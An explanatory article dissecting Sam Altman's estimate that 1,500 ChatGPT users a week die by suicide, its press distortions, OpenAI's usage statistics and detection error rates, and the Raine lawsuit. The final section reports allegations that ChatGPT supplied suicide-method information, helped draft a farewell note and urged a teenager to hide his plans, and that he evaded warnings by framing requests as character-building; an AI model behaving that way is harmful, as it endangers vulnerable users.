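# Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide

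## What Altman said and how it was repeated

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In an interview released on 10 September 2025, he estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide. He calculated this during the interview by multiplying the roughly 15,000 suicides worldwide each week by the roughly 10% of the world's population that uses ChatGPT. He cited no count of deaths and nothing from OpenAI's records. In effect, he applied the base rate of suicide (how common it is in the whole population) to ChatGPT's users.

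Altman worked out the 1,500 estimate in his head. Within a week, news outlets in several countries and a bereaved father writing to the US Senate had repeated it, and most of them had changed what the number referred to.

### The interview

The US broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed Altman on his show. Their topics included God, Elon Musk, the military and the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher. Some coverage, such as Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark*, was mostly about Balaji.

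Suicide came up because the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, had sued OpenAI and Altman two weeks earlier, on 26 August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant and validated his suicidal thoughts over several months. Carlson asked about the case, then moved on to assisted dying and military uses of AI. He later returned to Altman's conscience, saying that Altman was making heavy moral decisions and seemed "totally unbothered" by them.

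According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Altman told Carlson, "I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched." Carlson asked what he worried about, and Altman said all the things they had been talking about. When Carlson asked him to be a lot more specific, Altman picked suicide, which he called "maybe the hardest one".

Altman started from the number of deaths, saying "there are 15,000 people a week that commit suicide", and then estimated ChatGPT's reach as "About 10% of the world talking to ChatGPT". A tenth of 15,000 is 1,500, so he concluded that "like 1500 people a week" are talking to ChatGPT and "still committing suicide at the end of it". He added "assuming this is right" in the middle of that last sentence, after the figure, so it is hard to tell whether he doubted the 15,000, the 10% or the step of multiplying them. He probably meant the whole estimate.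 A second transcript, Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*, has the same numbers and the same hedge in the same place, so there isn't much doubt about the wording.

Altman took the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, a tenth, and applied it to the people who die by suicide. This assumes that they use ChatGPT about as much as everyone else. He didn't state that assumption or give a reason to believe it.

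Altman immediately added, "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives." He said that maybe OpenAI could have said something better, been more proactive, or given better advice about getting help and finding someone to talk to.

There are three claims in this short passage, and they have very different support:

- **They used ChatGPT.** This is the only claim that comes out of the sum, and "used" here means any use at all. Someone who asked for a recipe on Monday and died on Friday is one of the 1,500. The phrase "at the end of it" makes it sound as if a conversation led up to the death, but the arithmetic has no information about what anyone typed, or when.
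- **They raised suicide with it.** No number stands behind this one. Altman may have had grounds for his "probably" (he had said earlier that people were relying on these systems more and more for mental health), but he didn't give any. If half of the 1,500 raised the subject, then 750 people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT and go on to die. If one in ten did, it is 150.
- **It did not save them.** This is true by definition, because everyone in the group died, and the "probably" has nothing to do. For the same reason, anyone whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide is alive and so outside the estimate. Altman had said a little earlier that he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT saved. The open question is in his maybes, about whether a better reply would have changed the outcome, and no multiplication can settle that.

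Carlson didn't ask about any of this. He replied that Altman had already accepted suicide for the terminally ill and so "wouldn't feel bad about that", and the two went back to arguing about assisted dying in Canada.

### Calling the authorities

Earlier in the same interview, in his answer about the Raine case, Altman raised a policy idea that got at least as much press as the number. He said that if a user talks about suicide, ChatGPT will repeatedly urge them to call a hotline, "but we will not call the authorities for you". That was OpenAI's stated position at the time. On 2 September, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) had reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement.

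Altman then suggested an exception, saying it would be "very reasonable" for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. He qualified this more carefully than his later estimate of 1,500. He said that experts disagree and that the idea was "not yet like a final position" of OpenAI's. He added that it would be a real change because user privacy matters a lot.

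Altman never connected his idea of an exception for young people to the estimate, which covers people of all ages worldwide. News reports tended to put the two side by side, which makes it easy to read the exception as OpenAI's answer to the 1,500 deaths, even though it would not apply to any of the adults among them.

Some reports also dropped Altman's hedges. Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police suicidal teens* quoted his remark and then called it "this new policy". A later ConsumerAffairs article, *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, gave the remark in different words and reported that Altman made it to the Guardian instead of to Carlson.

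OpenAI later adopted a version of the idea. In its post *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, the company said it would try to contact the parents of any under-18 user with suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan) and, if it couldn't reach them, the authorities. Information Age's *ChatGPT wants to check your age soon even using ID* quotes the condition for contacting the authorities, "in case of imminent harm". That seems stricter than the condition in the interview, which required only that the young person be talking about suicide seriously.

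### The press versions

Fortune magazine reported the story the next day. Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, gave the 15,000 deaths a week and wrote that "if 10% of them are ChatGPT users", then roughly 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts may have spoken to the system before killing themselves. "Them" refers to the people who died, whereas Altman's 10% was a share of the world's population. The change is easy to miss because both versions give 1,500.

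Roytburg's wording misreports what Altman said, but it states more clearly the assumption his calculation depends on. The total is 1,500 only if a tenth of the people who died were users, and Roytburg includes that "if", which Altman left unspoken. But a reader of Fortune would not learn that the 10% was a figure for ChatGPT's reach, and might well think Altman had picked it as an example. Roytburg also left out Altman's guess about what people discussed, "They probably talked about it", and went directly to "We probably didn't save their lives".

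The "if" then spread to the Chinese edition of the article, Roytburg's *OpenAI创始人:ChatGPT推出以来,未曾有过一夜安眠* (2025), and to *Sam Altman admits having sleepless nights since ChatGPT launch* (2025), from the Indian business news site Storyboard18. Storyboard18 wrote "if just 10% of those individuals" had interacted with ChatGPT, and the word "just" makes the 10% look like a cautious minimum. It also replaced Altman's 15,000 a week with the World Health Organization's 720,000 a year, a tenth of which is about 1,400 a week rather than 1,500. Storyboard18 seems to have worked from Fortune's article and not from the interview. Both outlets give Germany as an example of a country with legal assisted suicide, whereas Carlson had named Canada and Switzerland.

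ConsumerAffairs, a US consumer news site, changed the claim in a different way. Its article *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*, which credited the Guardian, said Altman feared that as many as 1,500 people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before going on to die. This made Altman's guess that "they probably talked about it" part of the number. The article also added "as many as", which turned a rough middle figure into an upper limit that Altman never set. Further down, it gave the calculation correctly, as ChatGPT's share of the world's population applied to 15,000 deaths. But the bullet points at the top said that as many as 1,500 people a week "may be at risk", which is a different claim, since far more people are at risk of suicide in a given week than die by it.

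The site's follow-up a day later, ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*, gives three different figures. According to the summary at the top, "thousands" may discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly. In the body, as many as 1,500 may do so before dying by suicide. Near the end, ChatGPT may be interacting each week with "hundreds who later take their lives". Only the 1,500 figure is Altman's. Both articles also quote him as saying that the issue "keeps me awake at night", while in the transcripts he says he hasn't had a good night of sleep. This small difference suggests that the quotations had been relayed through a few other sources.

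The biggest error is in *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users*, from the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. One sentence says Altman revealed that ChatGPT may be discussing suicide with up to 1,500 users a week. This omits the deaths and turns his figure into an estimate of how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, most of whom do not die by it. As an estimate of that, 1,500 is too low by a factor of several hundred, since OpenAI later put the number at over a million a week. The word "revealed" also misleadingly suggests that Altman was disclosing internal company data.

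Madhyamam's next paragraph does give the whole calculation correctly, including the 10% of the world and the guess that people had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The article then adds that many people still die "despite these conversations", which suggests that ChatGPT's responses may not always work. That may well be true, but Altman only guessed that the conversations took place. Nobody had observed them, so they can't be evidence of how well ChatGPT responds.

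### The Senate testimony

On 16 September, six days after the interview, Adam Raine's father Matthew testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), he told the senators that by Altman's estimate 1,500 users a week could be "talking explicitly about suicide" with ChatGPT before killing themselves. This is close to the ConsumerAffairs version but adds "explicitly", whereas Altman had said only that they probably talked about it.

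Raine then made a much stronger claim: "OpenAI and Sam Altman know who these people are." The estimate does not support this, because OpenAI could multiply 15,000 by 10% without looking at any accounts. But Raine also had OpenAI's internal flags in mind. He said that its systems flag messages about self-harm, as they had flagged his son's, and that the company does not call parents or authorities. If so, OpenAI could in principle look up the accounts that sent those messages, but their users would be a different group from the 1,500. That group would include many people who survived and leave out those who never mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and the company could not tell from the flags alone who had died.

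He also quoted Altman's line about probably not saving their lives, and answered that "probably" was not good enough. He could have gone further, since Altman's estimate counts only people who died.

The figure seems to have reached the senators mainly in writing. In the hearing transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*, Raine's spoken opening statement keeps the account of Adam's conversations and the demand that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw the model his son had used, but it leaves out the Carlson interview and the 1,500 figure. In their amended complaint, Raine and Raine cite the interview for Altman's explanation of why OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

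## Testing the arithmetic

Altman multiplied two numbers, but his conclusion depends on four. The estimate that 1,500 users a week die by suicide is really a product of three factors:

**deaths per week × share of the world using ChatGPT × relative use**

Relative use is how likely people who die by suicide are to use ChatGPT, compared with everyone else. A value of 2 means they are twice as likely. Altman implicitly assumes a value of 1. His guess that these people "probably talked about it" depends on a fourth factor, the share of them who mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

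Altman was roughly right about the two factors he stated. The two he didn't state are much less certain and could change the estimate by far more.

### Deaths per week

The World Health Organization's (WHO) latest full estimate, in *Suicide data*, is 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 13,900 a week. Altman's figure of 15,000 a week would be about 780,000 a year. He may have remembered an older WHO figure of over 800,000 a year, or about 15,300 a week.

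His number is still within the range of serious estimates. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) estimates 746,000 deaths in 2021, with an uncertainty interval of 692,000 to 800,000. That interval is equivalent to between 13,300 and 15,300 deaths a week.

All of these figures are partly guesswork, because many suicides are never recorded as suicides. Depending on the country, a doctor, a coroner or the police must decide whether a death was a suicide. Families may hide it, and some countries treat suicidal behaviour as a crime. According to WHO, officials most often misclassify these deaths as "undetermined intent", and sometimes as accidents, homicides or deaths from unknown causes. Only 86 of the 183 member states in its 2021 estimates register deaths well enough for WHO to use their data directly. WHO relies on models for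 the other 97, which have about 61% of the world's suicides.

*How many people die by suicide each year?* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, puts global underreporting at 17.9% and the corrected toll at about one million a year. That would be 19,200 a week, which would make Altman's 15,000 too low. But the pooled rate comes from only 14 studies in 12 countries or regions, and the correction extends their results to the rest of the world. The correction may also count some deaths twice, because WHO's estimates already reclassify some deaths of undetermined intent as suicides, as Our World in Data's *How do global statistics on suicide differ between sources?* explains. So 15,000 is a fair round number, though a little higher than WHO's estimate.

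### The share of the world using ChatGPT

Around the time of the interview, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million weekly users, meaning people who used it at least once in a given week. That was 8.5% of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. Applying that share to WHO's figure of 13,900 suicides a week lowers the estimate from 1,500 to about 1,200.

Altman's 10% was probably a share of adults. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Altman left out the word "adult", but the adult share arguably suits his estimate better. Small children almost never die by suicide and rarely use chatbots, so including them would lower the share without making the estimate more accurate. A 10% share gives about 1,400 people a week.

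The user count may be too high, which would make the true share somewhat smaller. According to the press report *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, OpenAI acknowledges that it may count a logged-out person more than once if they use several devices.

ChatGPT has grown a lot since then. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported that it had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* has since reported more than one billion. One billion is about 12% of the world's population, which raises the estimate from 1,200 to roughly 1,700 a week. The whole increase comes from ChatGPT's growth, because both calculations use the same WHO death toll.

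Weekly users are also only some of the people who have ever used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the past seven days. Someone who confided in ChatGPT for months and stopped two weeks before dying would not count as a weekly user when they died, though they may be the kind of person Altman was worried about.

The choice of group matters a great deal where ChatGPT is popular. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults say they ever use it. Weaver and colleagues' figures for the United States and Canada give about 1,060 suicides a week. If 44% of those people had ever used ChatGPT, that would be about 470 a week. This is nearly a third of Altman's worldwide total, though the region has only 7% of the world's suicides. The estimate is rough because it also assumes that people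 who die by suicide are as likely to have used ChatGPT as other adults (a relative use of 1).

### Do people who die by suicide use it more or less?

Relative use also equals the suicide rate among ChatGPT users divided by the rate in the whole population. If the tenth of the world that uses ChatGPT accounted for a fifth of suicides, its suicide rate would be twice the average. So differences between users and other people, such as country, age or state of mind, can move relative use away from 1.

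**Geography** probably raises relative use slightly. Low- and middle-income countries have 73% of the world's suicides, according to WHO, but 80 to 84% of its people, according to *Suicidal ideation and behavior in youth in low- and middle-income countries*, so they have fewer suicides per person. Pharmacally's *Every Life Matters*, a summary of WHO's 2021 estimates, gives a rate of 11.8 per 100,000 in high-income countries and between 7.0 and 10.5 in the other income groups. If people in high-income countries were three times as likely to use ChatGPT as people elsewhere, relative use would be about 1.13. The threefold gap is an assumption, and the real gap is narrowing, since OpenAI reports the fastest relative growth in less developed countries.

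More than one in four suicides occur in India, according to *Trends and risk factors for suicide mortality in India from 2001–2019*, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* calls the country one of ChatGPT's largest markets by weekly users. But India has over 1.4 billion people, so even a huge number of users can be a modest share of its population.

China and Russia both block ChatGPT, according to *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post. Leaving out China hardly changes the ratio, because East Asia, which in Weaver and colleagues' regions is mostly China, has about 18% of the world's suicides and about the same share of its people. Leaving out Russia lowers the ratio a little, because eastern Europe has the highest suicide rate of any region, more than twice the world average.

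**Age** has the opposite effect. Weaver and colleagues put the average age at death by suicide at 47, and the highest rates are among people aged 70 and over. ChatGPT's users are younger. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of its messages in mid-2025, though young people may send more messages each. Pew Research Center's data is more useful because it measures the share of people who use ChatGPT. It found that 61% of US adults under 30 ever use it, compared with 19% of those 65 and over.

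This mismatch lowers the estimate only slightly. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* reports that 56% of suicides happen before the age of 50, and roughly 64% of the world's adults are under 50. If adults under 50 are twice as likely to use ChatGPT as those over 50, which is about the American ratio, then based on age alone, people who die by suicide are 0.95 times as likely to use it as adults overall. A fourfold gap would lower that figure to about 0.92. The gap is probably shrinking, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 are sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country.

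So on these crude assumptions, the effects of age and geography roughly cancel out. Neither accounts for whether people turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, which may matter most.

#### Surveys of people with suicidal thoughts

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, by Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), looked at this more directly by surveying 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. The survey asked how often they used AI tools to deal with mental health concerns, and whether they had thought in the past year about killing themselves. About 18% had such thoughts at least "sometimes", which the study counted as suicidal ideation.

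The odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health were 2.42 times as high for those respondents as for others (95% interval 1.49 to 3.95), after the researchers accounted for things like age, income and symptoms of depression. Heavy use meant using AI for this purpose every day, for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days.

Altman's estimate counts any use at all, so it would be a mistake to plug 2.42 into the formula and more than double his number. Ueda and colleagues also found practically no difference for people who used AI for mental health at least once a week (adjusted odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.78 to 1.36). That fits fairly well with the ratio of 1 that Altman's estimate implicitly assumes.

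The researchers adjusted the 1.03 figure for depression and anxiety, which makes sense if the aim is to isolate the role of suicidal thoughts. The unadjusted ratio would suit Altman's estimate better, because people who die by suicide are often depressed too. Respondents with moderate to severe symptoms had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health, so the unadjusted ratio for people with suicidal thoughts is probably somewhat above 1.03.

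There are other reasons to be careful with the survey:

- The respondents came from a commercial online panel. The researchers set quotas for age, sex, race and ethnicity, but they warn that the sample isn't nationally representative and may have too many digitally engaged people.
- Only 99 respondents were heavy users, which is why the interval around 2.42 is so wide.
- The questions were about AI for mental health, and not about ChatGPT or about AI use in general.
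- Nobody over 49 took part, although 44% of suicides worldwide happen at 50 or older.
- Very few people with suicidal thoughts die by suicide. Nearly a fifth of the sample had such thoughts within a year, while the worldwide death rate is about 9 per 100,000 a year. The few who die could use AI quite differently from the many who don't.

A second US survey, *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, gives similar but less specific evidence. Of the adults surveyed, 24% had used language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) for their mental health, and those users had poorer mental health than the rest. The researchers thought their sample had too many technology adopters, and after a conservative adjustment they estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults used language models this way. The survey suggests that distressed people are over-represented among those who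 use AI for support, but it doesn't show whether they are over-represented among all ChatGPT users.

A relative use somewhat above 1 seems more likely than one far below it, but this evidence can't rule out either 0.5 or 2.

### How many mentioned suicide?

The fourth factor is even harder to estimate. Ueda and colleagues asked about mental health concerns in general, so their data don't measure how many people brought up suicide with a chatbot. They found that people mostly turn to family and friends first and that 13% of respondents turn to no one, so some people who use ChatGPT every day may never tell it that they are thinking about suicide. OpenAI later reported that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that figure can't be used here either, because it covers all users and nearly all of them survive.

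The table shows how much the two unknown factors matter. It uses 13,900 deaths a week and the 2026 share of 12%. The values for relative use and the share who mentioned suicide are illustrations, not estimates.

| Relative use | Users who die by suicide each week | If 10% mentioned suicide to ChatGPT | If 50% did |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 830 | 83 | 420 |
| 1 | 1,700 | 170 | 830 |
| 2 | 3,300 | 330 | 1,700 |

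The estimated number of people who discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died by suicide ranges from 83 to 1,700 a week, a twentyfold difference, even with Altman's two inputs unchanged. Replacing his figure of 15,000 suicides a week worldwide with WHO's changes the result by only about 7%.

### Overlap and cause

The calculation estimates how many of the people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT. Even with perfect values for all four factors, it would not show that ChatGPT caused or failed to prevent a single death. The same calculation would give 1,500 for any product that a tenth of the world uses, such as a messaging app. If everyone on Earth used ChatGPT, the estimate would include every suicide in the world, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

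We would expect 1,500 users a week to die by suicide if ChatGPT made no difference and its users were otherwise typical. Altman's number can't be evidence of harm, because he got it by assuming that users' risk is average.

The estimate can't be evidence of safety either. ChatGPT could prevent 300 suicides a week and contribute to 300 others, and the total would stay the same. A better measurement of relative use wouldn't settle the matter. If the ratio were 2, ChatGPT might be making people worse, or people already at high risk might be turning to it for help, and we couldn't tell which from the ratio alone.

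## What OpenAI's usage data show

Altman's estimate used no data on what people type into ChatGPT. OpenAI published such data on 27 October 2025, nearly seven weeks after the interview, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages have explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

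These percentages come from real conversations, so they are much better evidence than Altman's guess that the people in his estimate "probably talked about it". They suggest that a great many people bring up suicide with ChatGPT. But OpenAI reported nothing about what happened to those people afterwards, so the percentages don't show how many of them died.

### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

OpenAI gave only percentages, which journalists converted into numbers of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. The same calculation for psychosis and mania gave 560,000.

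The 0.05% is a share of messages, so multiplying it by 800 million users in the same way, which gives 400,000, does not show how many people sent them. That would require knowing how many of these messages each person sent. Suppose 1,000 users send 20 messages each in a week, and ten of those 20,000 messages (0.05%) show signs of suicidal ideation. The share of users who sent them could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one person sent all ten, to 1%, if ten different people sent one each.

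The share of messages is lower than the share of users, even though the definition for messages is broader and includes hints and thoughts without a plan. This is probably because people in crisis also send many ordinary messages. Someone who asks for homework help all week and writes about ending their life on Saturday adds one person to the user count but only a few messages to the message count.

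Most outlets used 1.2 million or "over 1 million", but they described these people differently. ABC7 News' headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, would also cover a student writing an essay on suicide prevention, or someone grieving for a relative. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* says the 1.2 million talk about suicidal ideation, which is also broader than OpenAI's category, because many people think about suicide without planning or intending it. The 1.2 million figure is probably too low for both of these groups. Bentley et al. (2026), in a journal paper on chatbot safety, kept OpenAI's category but presented a possible sign as a definite one by dropping the word "potential" and writing that these users "indicate a suicide plan or intent".

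Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding OpenAI's three categories together would count them more than once. The sum of the three shares, 0.37% or about 3 million people, is therefore an upper limit. If the categories overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million. Platformer's subheading says that "millions" of people send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The total for those two categories is between 1.2 and 2.4 million, so "millions" is right only if few people are in both.

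### How OpenAI makes the count

OpenAI relies on automated detection because nobody could read the conversations of 800 million people. It wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining sensitive conversations, and outside experts reviewed the definitions. A detection system then flags conversations that seem to fit them.

The choice of definition can greatly change the result. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarised a study of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which either 0.21% or 4.90% were related to mental health, depending on the definition. OpenAI's category is narrower than "mental health", and the word "explicit" presumably excludes some borderline cases, but OpenAI still has to decide how to classify a novelist's scene, a song lyric or a remark like "I can't do this any more".

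The detector can also miss people who are at risk and flag people who aren't (false positives). Making it more sensitive means it misses fewer people but produces more false positives. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

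A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are at risk, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,800 | 99,810 |
| All users | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Fewer than half of the 190 flagged users are at risk. The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of the people who are not at risk, but that group is so large that the other 0.1% make up most of the users it flags. The number of flagged users is also nearly double the number actually at risk.

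If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others, it would flag about 100 users in total, including about ten who were not at risk. The count would still be right, because the detector would also have missed ten people who were at risk. So a detector that makes mistakes can still produce an accurate count, and the 1.2 million could be too high or too low.

In its post, OpenAI doesn't give either error rate for its system or say whether the 0.15% is the raw share of users with flagged conversations or a figure corrected for expected mistakes. If it is the raw share, false positives can't exceed 0.15% of users, because the detector flagged only 0.15%.

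That would be a very low rate. In a test, the classifier in the study that epocrates summarised wrongly flagged about 5% of the unrelated conversations, and a third of its flags were false positives. If an equally accurate classifier searched for something with a prevalence of 0.15%, only about one flag in 40 would be correct. OpenAI's detector must produce far fewer false alarms than that, but half the people it flags could still be false positives.

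### Setting 1.2 million beside 1,500

Altman's 1,500 is an estimate of all users who die by suicide each week, whether or not they ever mentioned suicide to ChatGPT. Some of them may therefore not be among the 1.2 million users with flagged conversations, nearly all of whom survive the week. Dividing 1,500 by 1.2 million gives one in 800, but this is not the weekly suicide rate among flagged users.

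The ratio doesn't depend on how many people use ChatGPT. With half as many users, the same calculations would give 600,000 flagged users and 750 suicides, which is still 1 in 800. The ratio is the world's average suicide rate divided by the share of users whom OpenAI's system flags, and neither figure measures how often flagged users die.

The death rate among flagged users would be 1 in 800 only if Altman's estimate were correct and all 1,500 people had a flagged conversation in the week they died. The second assumption is very hard to believe, because it means that none of them used ChatGPT only for unrelated things such as recipes, none hid their plans from it, and the detector missed no one. Treating 1 in 800 as the death rate among users who are actually planning suicide would also require the 1.2 million to be an accurate count of them.

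If a tenth of the 1,500 had a flagged conversation that week, the week's suicide rate among flagged users would be 1 in 8,000. If flagged users died by suicide at the world's average rate, about two would die each week. The real number is surely higher than two, since people planning suicide are at much greater risk than average, but these data can't narrow it further. That would require following the flagged users to find out who died.

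### Weeks and years

The 1.2 million figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get the number of people who have these conversations in a year. The result, 62 million, would count the same person again for each week in which they had one. If the system flagged the same people every week, the yearly total would still be 1.2 million. If each person had flagged conversations in four weeks of the year on average, it would be about 16 million. OpenAI's post has no figure for how often the same people reappear.

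Unlike weekly counts of people with flagged conversations, weekly deaths can be added up over a year, because a person can die only once. Altman's 1,500 a week comes to 78,000 a year. Another reason to distrust the 1 in 800 figure is that it depends on the period counted. If 16 million people had flagged conversations in a year, dividing by 78,000 deaths would give about 1 in 200 for the same users.

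The time window matters just as much when comparing the 0.15% with surveys. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's figure, but it covers a year rather than a week. If each person had such thoughts in only one week of the year, the average weekly rate would be 12.6% divided by 52, or about 0.24%. Such thoughts often last longer or come back, so the true weekly rate is probably well above that minimum. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.35% for the 18% that Ueda and colleagues found among US adults under 50.

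Even the lowest possible survey rates are higher than 0.15%, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are less suicidal than other people. The surveys asked about suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI looked for explicit signs of planning or intent, which are rarer. People also had to reveal these signs to ChatGPT to be counted. And young Americans aren't typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide.

At a rate of 0.24%, 1.9 million of any 800 million people would think about suicide in a given week, whether or not they used a chatbot. The figure of 1.2 million is therefore also not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal.

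### Has anything updated the 0.15%?

OpenAI called the October 2025 figures an initial analysis. It warned that they "may change materially" as its methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. Platformer hoped for new data within six months or a year. In early October 2026, 0.15% still seemed to be OpenAI's latest public figure. Three releases from 2026 cover related subjects but mostly measure other things.

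In August, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, released MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk about mental health with ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information, which Transluce used to make the simulated users in its tests more realistic. Outsiders rarely get such a view of these conversations. However, the dataset can't be used to estimate how many people discuss mental health with chatbots, because that would also require knowing how many users never bring it up.

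OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, describes a benchmark for grading AI replies. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover a wide range of conversations, whereas most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. Because a benchmark's developers choose its contents, the mix of conversations can't show how common suicidal planning is among users.

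In October, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, and it shared some of the early data in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. The story doesn't give a rate of suicidal conversations among teenagers, which would have been far more useful here because a teenager can describe a suicide plan in much less than 15 minutes.

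On the same day, according to Geo News, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of OpenAI's alerts to parents, using more than a dozen accounts it had created. When teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, the alerts often came late or never. OpenAI replied that the testing did not "accurately reflect" its safeguards, because the link between a parent's and a teenager's account can take hours to become active. Common Sense Media said it had linked some of the accounts for long enough and still got no timely alerts. The test used too few accounts to estimate how many cases OpenAI misses, and OpenAI may require stronger evidence to alert a parent than to count someone in its statistics. Still, the test is a reason to take missed cases as seriously as false positives.

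ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so the 1.2 million would rise to about 1.5 million if the 0.15% had stayed the same for a year. OpenAI's own warnings are a good reason to doubt that it has.

Critics object to relying on the company's numbers at all. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames much of the gap in knowledge on the "intentional opacity" of big technology companies. For the 0.15% figure, OpenAI wrote the definitions, ran the detector and decided what to publish. Without the error rates, or a breakdown by age or country, outsiders can't check the result. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer a low number, since the Raines were suing it at the time.

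On the other hand, OpenAI could have published nothing, and the figure it did publish led to headlines about a million suicidal users. Privacy is also a good reason not to share people's conversations, although OpenAI could still publish its error rates.

Platformer wanted new data partly to see whether OpenAI's changes to the model had made these problems less common. That would be hard to tell even from a careful count, because a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could mean that fewer users were in danger, that people had stopped confiding in ChatGPT because it kept giving them hotline numbers, or that OpenAI had narrowed its definition.

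## Whether ChatGPT's replies could have made a difference

After saying "We probably didn't save their lives", Altman wondered whether OpenAI could have said something better. His question is about what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently or if these people had never used it.

The answer can depend on which of those two alternatives ChatGPT's replies are compared with. A reply might be worse than a therapist's but better than silence, in which case a better reply might have saved the person, but ChatGPT didn't harm them. Or every reply might be kind and sensible, and the person might still be worse off because they talked to a chatbot instead of their mother. Nobody can observe what would have happened with different replies, so all the evidence is indirect.

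### Adam Raine

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and, according to his parents' lawsuit, was confiding in it about suicide by November. They allege that it encouraged him to think positively at first, but that from January 2025 it gave him information about methods and later helped him draft a farewell note. They also allege that when he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. That allegation is the most relevant to whether ChatGPT's replies could have made a difference, because it describes a moment when a different reply might have led someone to step in.

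In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the filing, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, also got information from other sources, and avoided the warnings by pretending to be "building a character". The filing also said that Adam had described reaching out to people in his life and being ignored. The suit is still pending in San Francisco County Superior Court.

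Much of what both sides say could be true. ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline 100 times and also talked Adam out of telling his family. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT, but they don't show that its replies made no difference, since a bad reply is probably most dangerous to someone already at high risk. OpenAI also argued that he broke its terms of service, which may matter for liability but has no bearing on whether different replies would have changed the outcome.

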